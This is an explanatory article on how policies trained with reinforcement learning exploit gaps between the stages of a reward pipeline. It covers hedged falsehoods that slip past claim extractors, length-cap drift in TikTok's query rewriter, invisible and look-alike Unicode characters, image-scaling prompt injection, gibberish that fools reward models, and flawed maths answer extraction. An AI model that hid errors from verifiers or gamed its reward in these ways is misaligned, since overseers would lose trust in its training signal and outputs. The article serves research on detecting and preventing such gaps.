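# How trained models exploit gaps between the stages of a reward pipeline

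## How a staged reward is computed and what training does with it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, the model is given a prompt, writes several responses, and receives a numerical reward for each one. Training then changes the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The model being trained is usually called the *policy*.

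In earlier systems, rewards mostly came from people or from a second model trained on people's preferences. For mathematics, code and some factual writing, software now computes them, often in several steps. One program cleans or cuts the response, another picks out the part to judge, a verifier checks that part (against an answer key or a set of tests, for example), and a formula combines the results into one number. This sequence is called a *reward pipeline*. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so a policy could in principle raise its reward without writing less bad content, by putting that content in a form that an early stage removes. Whether trained policies do this is an empirical question.

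### From rewards to updates

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the pipeline gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each response gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around that average.

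Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose one of four responses is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly on tasks that are too easy or too hard, and also when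 the policy's responses have become very similar.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. A modest bonus for one response therefore affects training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong, provided the rewards in the group are otherwise equal.

When the reward arrives once, at the end of a response, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. A muddled derivation that ends in the right answer is reinforced as much as the answer, so training acts on text that the verifier never received. Over many groups, the effects on such text should roughly cancel if it has no relation to the reward, but they won't if it tends to appear alongside rewarded answers.

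### The chain, and one answer's way through it

A staged reward is a composition of functions:

$$R(\text{text}) = \text{aggregation}(\text{verification}(\text{extraction}(\text{preprocessing}(\text{text}))))$$

Suppose a policy is asked to write about Marie Curie, and its reward is the share of its factual claims that a verifier finds supported. It writes: "**Marie Curie** was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes. She may also have discovered penicillin."

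1. *Preprocessing* strips the bold type and would cut anything beyond a length limit. This answer is short, so all three sentences survive.
2. *Extraction* turns the text into a list of claims. Suppose the extractor takes only definite statements and skips a sentence containing "may". Two claims come out.
3. *Verification* looks up both claims and finds both supported.
4. *Aggregation* divides supported claims by extracted claims: 2/2 = 1.

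If the last sentence had read "She also discovered penicillin", the extractor would have passed on three claims, the verifier would have rejected that one because Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, and the reward would have been ⅔. The verifier returned the right verdict on every claim it received in both versions. The difference was in the extraction stage's *coverage*, the share of the content needing judgment that the stage passes on. Coverage was three claims out of three with this wording, but two out of three with the original. The dropped claim was missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the reward, so it counted as neither right nor wrong.

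The example is invented, but rewards with a similar structure exist. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines one that depends on how many claims are supported and how many there are in total, with a relevance term that contributes little.

If the hedged answer is grouped with three answers that assert the penicillin claim outright, the rewards are 1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, and the hedged falsehood gets the full advantage of +1.73. This is a strong incentive to hide mistakes, but an answer that leaves penicillin out altogether also scores 2/2. GRPO therefore favors the hidden falsehood over the open one, but not over the shorter, honest answer. Which of the two high-scoring answers becomes more common depends largely on how often the policy already writes each.

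Pipelines differ on whether they count dropped content as neutral. *VeriLogic* (2026), which trains models on logic problems with several lines of proof, uses two rules. A final answer that the parser cannot read earns zero for both the answer and consistency, which under GRPO is a penalty whenever other responses in the group earn more. An unreadable line of proof gets a local reward of zero, but the system also masks its tokens, which removes the line from the local feedback.

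Designers also deliberately limit which parts of a response a reward covers. In the mathematics training of *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule checked that answer. A second reward checked that the reasoning was between the correct tags, and the pipeline added the two rewards with equal weight. DeepSeek chose not to constrain the content of the reasoning. For general prompts, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while the safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

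The last stage affects how much reward a model gains from an omission. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an instruction-following reward with about 22 requirements per prompt, which is 1 only if the response meets every requirement. If the reward were an average, concealing a single failure would add about 0.05. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it raises the reward from 0 to 1 if everything else passes. However, this checklist comes with the prompt, so missing content normally fails its item. In the Curie example, the checklist came from the response, so leaving out a claim shortened it. A fixed checklist is weaker against omission when an item is a prohibition, such as "contains no false statements", because a judge that doesn't receive the offending passage will pass that item.

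### Kinds of error

A reward pipeline emits a *proxy reward*, which may differ from the *true reward*, the number its designer intended. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, define the two basic errors for rewards of 0 or 1. A *false positive* rewards a bad response, and a *false negative* rejects a good one. Their rates are

$$\rho^+ = P(\text{proxy}=1 \mid \text{true}=0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{proxy}=0 \mid \text{true}=1).$$

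Both depend on what the designer wanted and on how much of the pipeline is being judged. A right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if the designer meant the steps to count. For the hedged Curie answer, the verifier has no false positive, but the pipeline has given a perfect score to an answer that contains a false claim. An audit that feeds extracted claims to the verifier and counts its mistakes would miss this error.

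Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separate errors by what they depend on. A *random* error has no relation to the prompt or the response once the true reward is fixed, like a coin flip that occasionally reverses the verdict. Here the rates are all one needs to know. A good response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one earns $\rho^+$, so the gap between them is

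$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct answers pass 80% of the time and incorrect ones 10%, so $J$ is the difference, 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group average, which leaves this difference to train on, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information, and below zero it moves the policy in the wrong direction. Gupta and Joshi find that the studies broadly fit this pattern, although random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty ties the policy to its starting point.

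A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the prompt or response. A string comparison that rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2" will do so every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gives a way to find such errors in mathematics checkers without human graders, by rewriting the reference answer. If the rewrite keeps the meaning, any rejection is certain to be a false negative, and if it changes the meaning, any acceptance is certain to be a false positive.

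The dangerous systematic false positives are the *exploitable* ones, which Gupta and Joshi define as those whose triggering feature the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. When Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an arithmetic verifier, random errors and most systematic false negatives delayed learning, while systematic false positives could stop progress early or destroy the policy's accuracy. The initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes occurred. Two better predictors were how often the policy already produced the trigger and whether responses containing it tended to be actually better or worse than the rest. Training can reinforce the trigger even if the policy has no representation of the verifier, because it only needs the policy's responses to vary and some variants to receive higher reward.

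### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter the loop. First, the reference labels may be wrong or incomplete, as they are for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a common set of programming exercises. Second, answer extraction and the verifier's configuration can introduce errors. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. Third, the checker itself, whether a rule, a test suite or a judge, can be wrong. Some language-model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. Fourth, the policy may have access to the checker or its surroundings. For instance, it may be able to overwrite the file that holds the tests.

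Content lost before verification falls mainly under the extraction point, but the survey's evidence there mostly shows correct answers being rejected. In mathematics, the best-studied domain, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer (their precision is at least 0.99) but miss some 7 to 14% of right ones, often because of format or notation. The four points also don't separately cover preparing the text or combining the verdicts, where a length limit or a formula that ignores unscored items can open the same kind of gap.

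### Omission, drift and verifier error

When a trained policy earns high rewards and its responses still contain bad content, at least three different things may have happened.

| | Did the verifier receive the bad content? | Does keeping it from the verifier raise the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded omission | No | Yes |
| Unpenalised drift | No | No |
| Verifier error | Yes, and judged it wrongly | Does not apply |

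There is a theoretical reason to expect *rewarded omission*. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses training on the preferences of people who observe only part of what a system does. If a policy is optimal for the reward these people give but not for the true reward, it must differ from a truly optimal policy by either making the evaluators overestimate it more or sacrificing real value so that they underestimate it less. This result applies to optimal policies, and real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so it establishes an incentive but doesn't show that GRPO produces such a policy.

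*Unpenalised drift* needs no such incentive. The closest idea in the literature is the "unforced drift" of *Controllable AI* (2026), in which a quantity moves because nothing in the training objective corrects it. That idea is broader because it also covers movement that the objective rewards. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) gives a cleaner example, in which a model reasons about an image, names an object and draws a box around it, but the reward depends only on the box. After 500 training steps, the boxes were slightly more accurate, but the share of samples with a correct box and the wrong object name had risen from 4.01% to 4.98%. The reward neither encouraged nor penalised the wrong names.

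An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* helps to separate the two. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that show some behaviour, $L$ its log-odds, and $g$ its reward edge over the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. Then under GRPO

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour with positive $g$ grows, one with negative $g$ shrinks, and one with $g$ near zero stays at its starting frequency. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes rare behaviours slow to take off even when they pay: at a frequency of 1% it is about 25 times smaller than at 50%. Reflection measured $\pi$ and $g$ before training from a few dozen scored groups, and reports that the equation correctly forecast whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

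For a suspected omission, the relevant $g$ compares the hidden version of some bad content with the open version of the same content. The omission is rewarded only if this $g$ is positive. If it is near zero, the equation predicts no change, so any growth must have another cause, most plausibly that the behaviour occurs together with something the pipeline does reward. The box-drawing result seems to fit this explanation. Among the boxes that the model newly got right after training, 15.8% had a wrong name, compared with 6.54% of correct boxes before training.

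An investigator first needs a record of what each stage passed to the next. If the bad content appears in the verifier's input, the verifier made an error, whatever else the policy has learned. If it doesn't, the investigator can rewrite the response so that the extractor picks up the content, without changing the meaning, and compute the reward again. A lower reward means that hiding the content raises the score. This doesn't show that training taught the policy to hide content, because the untrained model may have written the same way.

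The most useful template for studying what training does with a staged reward is an experiment on programs that pass weak tests, reported in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The experiment concerns verifier error, since the tests did run the faulty programs, but its design also suits staged rewards. Zhang trained the same models on the same tasks twice, changing only the test suite used to compute the reward, and tracked the share of rewarded programs that were wrong. Zhang also sampled the untrained models for comparison. The share did not grow, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. The advantage formula partly explains this result, because when a wrong program and a right one both passed, they received the same reward and the update could not favor one over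 the other.

Each of these observations is weak evidence alone. Training may have reinforced a behaviour that was already present in the untrained model, since reinforcement needs something to start from. A behaviour may also grow during training through drift, without omission being rewarded. Stronger evidence would be hidden content that becomes more common when the pipeline drops it, but not in a matched run where the pipeline passes it on and the verifier judges it correctly. Researchers have to count the bad content in the full responses, because counting only what reaches the verifier can't distinguish a policy that hides its mistakes from one that stops making them.

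## Preprocessing: length limits and altered text

Preprocessing often turns different responses into the same text. A length limit does this to responses that are identical up to the cutoff, and a program that merges synonyms or strips blank characters does it to responses that differ only in those ways. Responses that become identical receive the same reward, so training cannot favor one over the other, and bad content in the removed part is not penalized.

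### TikTok's query rewriter

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case, a language model at TikTok that rewrites search queries. When someone watches a video and then types a query, the model receives both and writes a more specific query, which the search engine uses as an extra signal for ranking results. Nobody can specify the correct rewrite, so the reward comes from the search engine's relevance model, which scores any pair of query and video from 0 to 1.

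The pipeline averages these scores over three sets of videos. $S_{\text{pos}}$ covers videos that users clicked, weighted by how often they did so. $S_{\text{neg}}$ covers videos that users saw and ignored, weighted in the same way, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ covers five videos picked at random. The base reward is

$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05},$$

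clipped to lie between 0.05 and 20. With invented scores of 0.4 for clicked videos, 0.3 for ignored ones and 0.04 for random ones, the reward is about 1.37. The random videos matter little because of the small exponent.

Like GRPO, the training method here compares samples. The policy generates 30 rewrites for each query, the system pairs the two best with the two worst, and training makes the better rewrite in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

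Both the generator and the live search engine limit a rewrite to 30 tokens. The relevance model scores the shortened rewrite, so that training matches what the search engine will use.

During a pilot deployment, a monitor recorded a slow weekly rise in the average length of rewrites and a sharp rise in the share that hit the length cap. The reward and its components were still improving. Wen and colleagues investigated and found two mechanisms.

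The policy had learned to append hedging clauses that named several things the user might have meant. The relevance model slightly favors word overlap, and clicked videos tend to cover more possible meanings than ignored ones, so the extra words raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ and barely changed $S_{\text{neg}}$. In the invented example, a hedge that raises $S_{\text{pos}}$ by 5% and changes nothing else raises the reward by about 6%. This is a verifier error rather than an omission, because the relevance model received all the hedging words and overrated them.

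The relevance model received no information about whether a rewrite was finished, so a rewrite that the generator cut off at 30 tokens still earned a normal score for those tokens. No text existed beyond the cap, because the generator stopped there too. Wen and colleagues' description of this as verbosity beyond the cap that the reward did not register is therefore not strictly accurate.

Wen and colleagues call both mechanisms exploitation of the reward, but unpenalised drift seems a better description of the one involving the cap. Hitting the cap earned nothing in itself, and it would become more common for two ordinary reasons. Hedging makes rewrites longer, so more of them reach 30 tokens. A cut-off rewrite also has no end marker, so when training makes such a rewrite more likely, it reinforces continuing for 30 tokens without reinforcing stopping. This would count as rewarded omission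 only if the words after the thirtieth token would lower the score if the system generated and scored them. Wen and colleagues don't report testing this.

### What the penalty changed

The repair was to multiply the base reward by two factors:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{c}$$

Here $L$ is the length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues use the length factor to discourage hedging and the other factor to discourage cut-offs. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses about 0.9% to the length factor and 2% to the cut-off factor, or 2.9% in total. Penalties this small can still matter because training depends on the ranking of the 30 samples, and many of them may have similar scores.

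To isolate the effect, Wen and colleagues retrained the model twice on the same week of data, once with the penalty and once without, and evaluated both versions on the following week.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off by the cap | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| $S_{\text{pos}}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| $S_{\text{pos}}/S_{\text{rand}}$ | 11.38 | 11.83 |

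It looks as if shorter rewrites were also better ones, but the main reward is weak evidence for that. Wen and colleagues define it as the full score, penalty included, and a model that runs into the cap less often loses less to the penalty. With 82% of rewrites cut off, the average penalty is about 2.4%, and with 38% it is about 1.1%. Dividing these out gives a base reward of roughly 1.366 without the penalty and 1.367 with it. So nearly all of the rise from 1.334 to 1.352 is the penalty shrinking. (This assumes that most finished rewrites were under 25 tokens and that cut-off rewrites had typical base rewards.)

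Drift would be expected to leave the base reward flat. The policy hit the cap less than half as often as before, and its base reward did not fall.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about hedging. If each cut-off rewrite counts as 30 tokens, the finished ones averaged about 16 tokens without the penalty and 19 with it, so all of the shortening came from fewer cut-offs. The length factor doesn't apply below 26 tokens, and even the full 2.9% penalty cancels the gain from a hedge only if the hedge raises $S_{\text{pos}}$ by less than about 2.6%. $S_{\text{pos}}$ also rose when the rewrites got shorter, but it should have fallen if hedges had been inflating it. Hedging may still have helped a sample when it competed with the policy's other samples for the same query, but this experiment doesn't show that.

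There is also no cut-off rate for the original model under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the 0.82 came from training. Each version comes from a single run.

The more durable change was to the deployment rule. Each week's candidate must improve on the deployed model on all three reward metrics in the table and stay within set bounds on four *stability metrics*, which don't depend on the relevance score. These are mean length, the cut-off rate, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens (how evenly the model spreads its probability over them) and surprisal (how low a probability the model assigns to its own output). Over five months the system trained 20 candidates and deployed 16. It held back one because the main reward fell and three because a stability metric left its bounds. In those three the reward metrics were flat, and the problem did not recur when the system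 retrained the following week. Wen and colleagues interpret these cases as drift that does not show up in the reward, which is also the most plausible explanation of what happened at the cap.

### When the answer comes last

A cap has nearly the opposite effect if the verifier needs the end of the response. In mathematics training the final answer usually comes last, so a cut-off response scores 0 even if it would have reached the right answer. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), overall training accuracy rose, but accuracy among the responses that finished fell sharply in the first 100 steps, so the early gains came from finishing more often rather than reasoning better. In an extreme case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 256-token cap cut off every response to a number puzzle. All the rewards in each group were equally bad, so the policy learned nothing until a cap of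 1,024 tokens reduced the share of cut-off responses to about 3%.

These are false negatives, and hiding content at the end of a response would be a bad strategy here. The usual remedy is to leave cut-off responses out of the update. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO, argues that penalising these responses punishes sound reasoning for its length, and reports that leaving them out made training more stable and raised accuracy. But a response left out of the update has an advantage of zero, so nothing pushes the policy away from overrunning.

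In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of cut-off responses they excluded when training models to write code. The more they excluded, the faster responses grew and the closer their length settled to the cap. Excluding 30% of the eligible cut-off responses made length grow about as fast as excluding every cut-off response. When they excluded every one, accuracy rose quickly and then dropped. To avoid this, they exclude only a random share, and never a response that has started to repeat itself.

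This is close to a controlled demonstration of drift at a length limit, since the experimenters changed only the penalty for overrunning. It isn't fully controlled, because hard problems need long solutions and the reward still favored long responses that finished correctly. The extra text isn't necessarily bad, but it can be repetitive. In *Part I* (2025), a growing proportion of the overlong responses repeated themselves without ever ending as training went on.

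Whether to exclude cut-off responses seems to depend on the size of the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that excluding them helped in earlier training stages with short caps, but that at 32,000 tokens the policy did better when they were penalized. That makes sense if a short cap mostly interrupts good work and a long one mostly interrupts rambling. *DAPO* uses a compromise, a penalty that grows with length once a response passes a set limit.

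*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives every cut-off attempt a fixed reward of −0.5 without scoring its content. If a finished attempt can score below −0.5, this rule rewards omission, because a policy that is about to fail does better by running on until the cap stops it. *RUBAS* also penalizes an empty reasoning section by 0.6, because a policy can otherwise satisfy safety requirements by leaving out its reasoning.

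### Text that two programs read differently

Length limits delete text, but other preprocessing problems come from text that is kept and that the next component interprets differently. The Unicode standard includes some characters that are invisible and others that look exactly like an ordinary letter from a different alphabet. Computers store each character as a number. A person sees only the shapes on the screen, while a language model receives the numbers after a program called a tokeniser has grouped them into tokens. An unexpected number inside a familiar word can make the tokeniser split the word into fragments or replace part of it with a token for unknown text.

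*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of up to five imperceptible changes per sentence. The changes used invisible characters, look-alike letters, and control codes that reorder or delete text on the screen.

| Task | Largest effect | Did invisible characters work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting toxic comments (IBM's classifier) | Performance fell by up to 75% | No |
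| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Attacker's chosen verdict in up to 80.0% of cases | Yes |
| Labelling names in text | Attacker's chosen label in up to 90.2% of cases | No |
| Classifying emotion | Attacker's chosen label in up to 79.2% of cases | No |

For the second task, an attacker who changes nothing gets the verdict they want about a third of the time. That task is the most relevant to reward pipelines because a verifier that compares a claim with a source makes much the same judgment.

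More recent figures for look-alike letters are similar. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text. Replacing 5% of characters lowered the detection rate from 100% to 87%, and replacing 20% lowered it to 59%. Replacing more than 20% made almost no further difference.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the four systems in the table. Boucher and colleagues think this is most likely because those systems' tokenisers discard them. The same character can therefore split a word in one program and be ignored by another, which puts a pipeline with several readers at more risk than a single classifier. If an extractor fails to recognise an altered name and drops the claim that contains it, a person reading the response sees a false claim that the verifier never receives. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) found a similar indirect effect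 in automated fact-checking. Altered characters in a piece of evidence often fell on the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs, which disrupted the classifier and, indirectly, the search for evidence.

Each transfer between stages can also repair or damage the text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes sending altered messages between real phones. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact, but the messaging app corrupted the text-reordering code before sending it. The verifier may therefore receive more or fewer odd characters than the policy produced.

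### What a verifier cannot recover

Images have the reverse problem, because two pictures can look different to a person and identical to a model. Vision systems usually shrink a picture before the model receives it, and many shrinking methods use only a few of the original pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that if the method shrinks each side by a factor $\beta$ and averages over a window $\sigma$ pixels wide, at most $\sigma^2/\beta^2$ of the original pixels affect the result. With $\beta=4$ and $\sigma=1$, that is one pixel in sixteen. Someone who can change those pixels can therefore control the small picture while leaving most of the large one unchanged.

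In their tests, the model classified the shrunken image as the attacker intended for nearly every method, and the lowest success rate was 87%. With two common libraries, most of the 36 participants missed the hidden picture when the original was more than five times larger on each side than the shrunken version. A third library, Pillow, widens its averaging window the more it shrinks an image, and people always spotted the manipulation with its two main methods. Using every pixel is therefore a good defense against this attack, but *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most such defenses fail when the attacker targets the shrinking step and the model together. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists in current systems. Its images contain written instructions that become readable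 only after shrinking, and they succeeded 58.75% of the time on average against four commercial models.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certified Interface Aliases* that preprocessing can limit a verifier's accuracy. They built pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but are identical, bit for bit, after preprocessing. Any verifier must treat both images alike, so its accuracy on each pair is exactly one half, and letting it reason for longer or look again does not improve this. If a share $\kappa$ of all pairs collide, no verifier can exceed an accuracy of $1-\kappa/2$. With 20% collisions, the ceiling is 90%. Of the 20 preprocessing set-ups they screened, 17 allowed such pairs.

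The argument assumes only that nothing bypasses the preprocessing, so it also holds for two responses that differ only past the length cap. Cakiroglu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if two inputs differ at all after deterministic preprocessing, some verifier can tell them apart. This clearly distinguishes a verifier that never received the bad content from one that misjudged it. An altered word reaches the verifier as unusual tokens, which better training could teach it to read, but no improvement to the verifier can recover a deleted paragraph.

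### Whether training finds what an attacker finds

A policy gets a number for each attempt, which is most of what an attacker needs. When Boucher and colleagues' search program received only the final label, without probabilities, its best success rate on the sentence-comparison task fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 79.6%. The search needed a few hundred scored attempts per sentence.

The larger difference is that the attacker's program puts unusual characters into every attempt, while a policy samples attempts from its own output distribution and almost never writes an invisible character. At 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, 1,000 steps produce 512,000 responses, so a behavior that occurs once in a million responses would probably not appear. Reflection's growth equation supports the same conclusion.

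Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a policy with GRPO against a leading reward model (a model that scores responses for quality), but scrambled the policy's text before it was scored. In one version, they looked up the policy's token IDs in the reward model's vocabulary, which differed from the policy's. In another, they shuffled the vocabulary at random. Either way, the policy's ordinary sentences reached the reward model as nonsense, so every attempt explored text that a policy would normally never write.

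Training then produced gibberish that scored far higher than GPT-5's reference answers. The reference answers averaged 17.48, while the gibberish averaged 33.64 with the mismatched vocabularies and 43.78 with the shuffled one, beating the reference answer in 97.6% and 100% of cases respectively. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat the reference answer, so the reward model did not simply give high scores to any strange input. Ordinary GRPO updates can evidently find such patterns once the policy samples in the right region. But the researchers created the mismatch deliberately and switched off the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point. A normal pipeline turns tokens back into text before passing them to another model, so the mismatched vocabularies would require an engineering mistake. The reward model also received all of the gibberish, which makes this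 another verifier error.

A cruder exploit needs no scrambling, only characters the policy already uses. *Chart-RVR* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded longer reasoning. In some runs the policy filled the space with line breaks or repetition, usually early in training, and training could collapse without recovering. Line breaks add to the token count even though a reader barely notices them. They are also among the most common characters in any response, so the policy found them easily. The developers made the reward gradual, with half of it available from 100 tokens and the rest only above a higher threshold.

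Neither run shows a policy using odd characters to keep content away from a verifier. The few checks for such characters in trained models have found little. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a language model to check trained policies' responses for unusual punctuation and nonsensical text, which were rare in the Llama models. This is weak evidence about invisible characters, because the checking model may not have detected them either.

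### Cleaning text before judging it

Verifiers used in training have this weakness, whether or not policies have found it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which empty characters and malformed tokens exposed flaws in model-based verifiers. The obvious precaution is to clean the text first. Boucher and colleagues tried converting text to an image and reading it back with character-recognition software, so that the model works from what a person would see. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike letters. It also lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software made mistakes. Deleting a standard list of invisible characters takes less computation, but some applications need those characters.

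Most of the evidence for cleaning text before a language-model judge scores it in training comes from other kinds of system. The closest measurement comes from a code checker built by Li and colleagues, which standardises spacing, converts between data formats and tries six or seven ways of comparing outputs before it rejects a program. They report about 25% better evaluation accuracy than with a stricter checker, and faster learning early in training.

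Cleaning lets the policy vary whatever is removed without affecting its reward, and this drawback matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video, with a reward that disregarded synonyms before comparing the model's words with the reference list. This is sensible, since "happy" and "joyful" should count as the same answer. But redundant words then went unpenalized, and each additional word was another chance to match the reference, so the trained model produced long lists of emotions. The extra guesses did reach the scoring formula, which penalized them too little, so most of the gain was again verifier error. The synonyms are closer to a rewarded omission, because a formula that counted each one as a separate wrong answer would have lowered the score. *AffectGPT-RL* used a remedy similar to TikTok's, multiplying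 the reward by a length penalty, and tested three versions of the penalty from strict to loose.

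## Answer extraction in mathematics training

A mathematics checker discards far more text than any cleaning step. A response may be thousands of tokens long, but the checker compares only one number or formula with the reference answer.

Unlike in the Marie Curie example, a policy gains nothing by hiding a wrong final answer, because a mathematics reward requires a match with the reference. A response with no extractable answer scores zero for correctness, just as a wrong answer does. To gain from the extraction step, a policy has to get the right answer extracted without committing to it, or collect some reward that doesn't depend on the answer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based checks resistant to manipulation, which seems right as far as hiding answers goes, although these checks do make errors, usually by rejecting right answers.

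### From response to verdict

A typical checker works in three steps.

1. *Finding the answer.* The prompt tells the policy where to put its final answer, for example between tags or inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula. The program searches for that marker. If it finds none, it may look for a phrase such as "final answer:" or take the last number in the response. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes, the training library verl has a default prompt for Qwen models that asks for a boxed answer, and its checker extracts the contents of the box.
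2. *Normalising it.* The program removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, units or two LaTeX commands for the same fraction.
3. *Comparing it with the reference.* The simplest checkers test whether the two strings are identical. Others also test whether the numbers agree within a small tolerance, or use computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal.

Example code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the answer with a search pattern that allows any text inside `\boxed{}` except curly braces. The pattern matches `\boxed{2}` but not `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, because LaTeX uses braces to write the fraction. Unless the response also contains something like "Answer:", the program extracts nothing and the right answer gets no reward for correctness.

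The same code gives a reward of 0.3 for any answer it can extract, right or wrong, and adds 0.2 if the response contains "Step" or "Therefore". Suppose four responses all contain "Therefore". One boxes the correct answer, `\frac{1}{2}`, which the code fails to extract, and the other three each box a wrong integer. The rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so under GRPO the correct response gets an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one gets +0.58. A policy could avoid this by leaving out the box and writing "Answer: \frac{1}{2}" on its own line, without a full stop. This adaptation would be harmless because the answer stays the same.

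Extraction can also give a wrong answer full reward. Suppose a problem asks how many pages Ana reads each day if she finishes a 42-page book in 6 days. The correct answer is 7. If a response ends, "Ana reads 6 pages a day for 7 days," a program that takes the last number extracts 7, which matches the reference, and the response earns 1. A correct response that ends, "Ana reads 7 pages a day for 6 days," earns 0. The comparison works correctly in both cases, but the program has extracted the wrong number.

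### How often checkers reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o labelled the responses as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human ones. For responses from a strong open reasoning model, the checkers rejected the following shares of right answers:

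| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% |

The verl checker mostly matches strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. One rejected answer was 45° where the reference was π/4, and another was $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the reference used the symbol for choosing 4 items from $n$. Both are failures of comparison, so the table measures the whole checker, not just extraction.

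The Hugging Face checker rejected more right answers from stronger models, because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers. On general science questions, the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers.

*Where the Verifier Fails* uses an audit of equivalent rewrites to isolate normalisation and comparison. A string-based checker derived from the one for *DeepSeekMath* accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. A checker that tries string, numerical and algebraic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. Hugging Face's Math-Verify library accepted 79.9% in its default LaTeX configuration and 53.8% when restricted to plain expressions.

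These four figures are only partly comparable. The audit scores each checker only on the forms of answer it is supposed to handle, so the rewrites that count overlap but differ between checkers. The string-based checker scored highest, but it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, and the audit did not count those rejections against it.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default Math-Verify failures. Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. An extractor that takes everything after "Answer:" will often include that full stop, so the extractor and the comparison program can reject a correct answer even when each works as designed.

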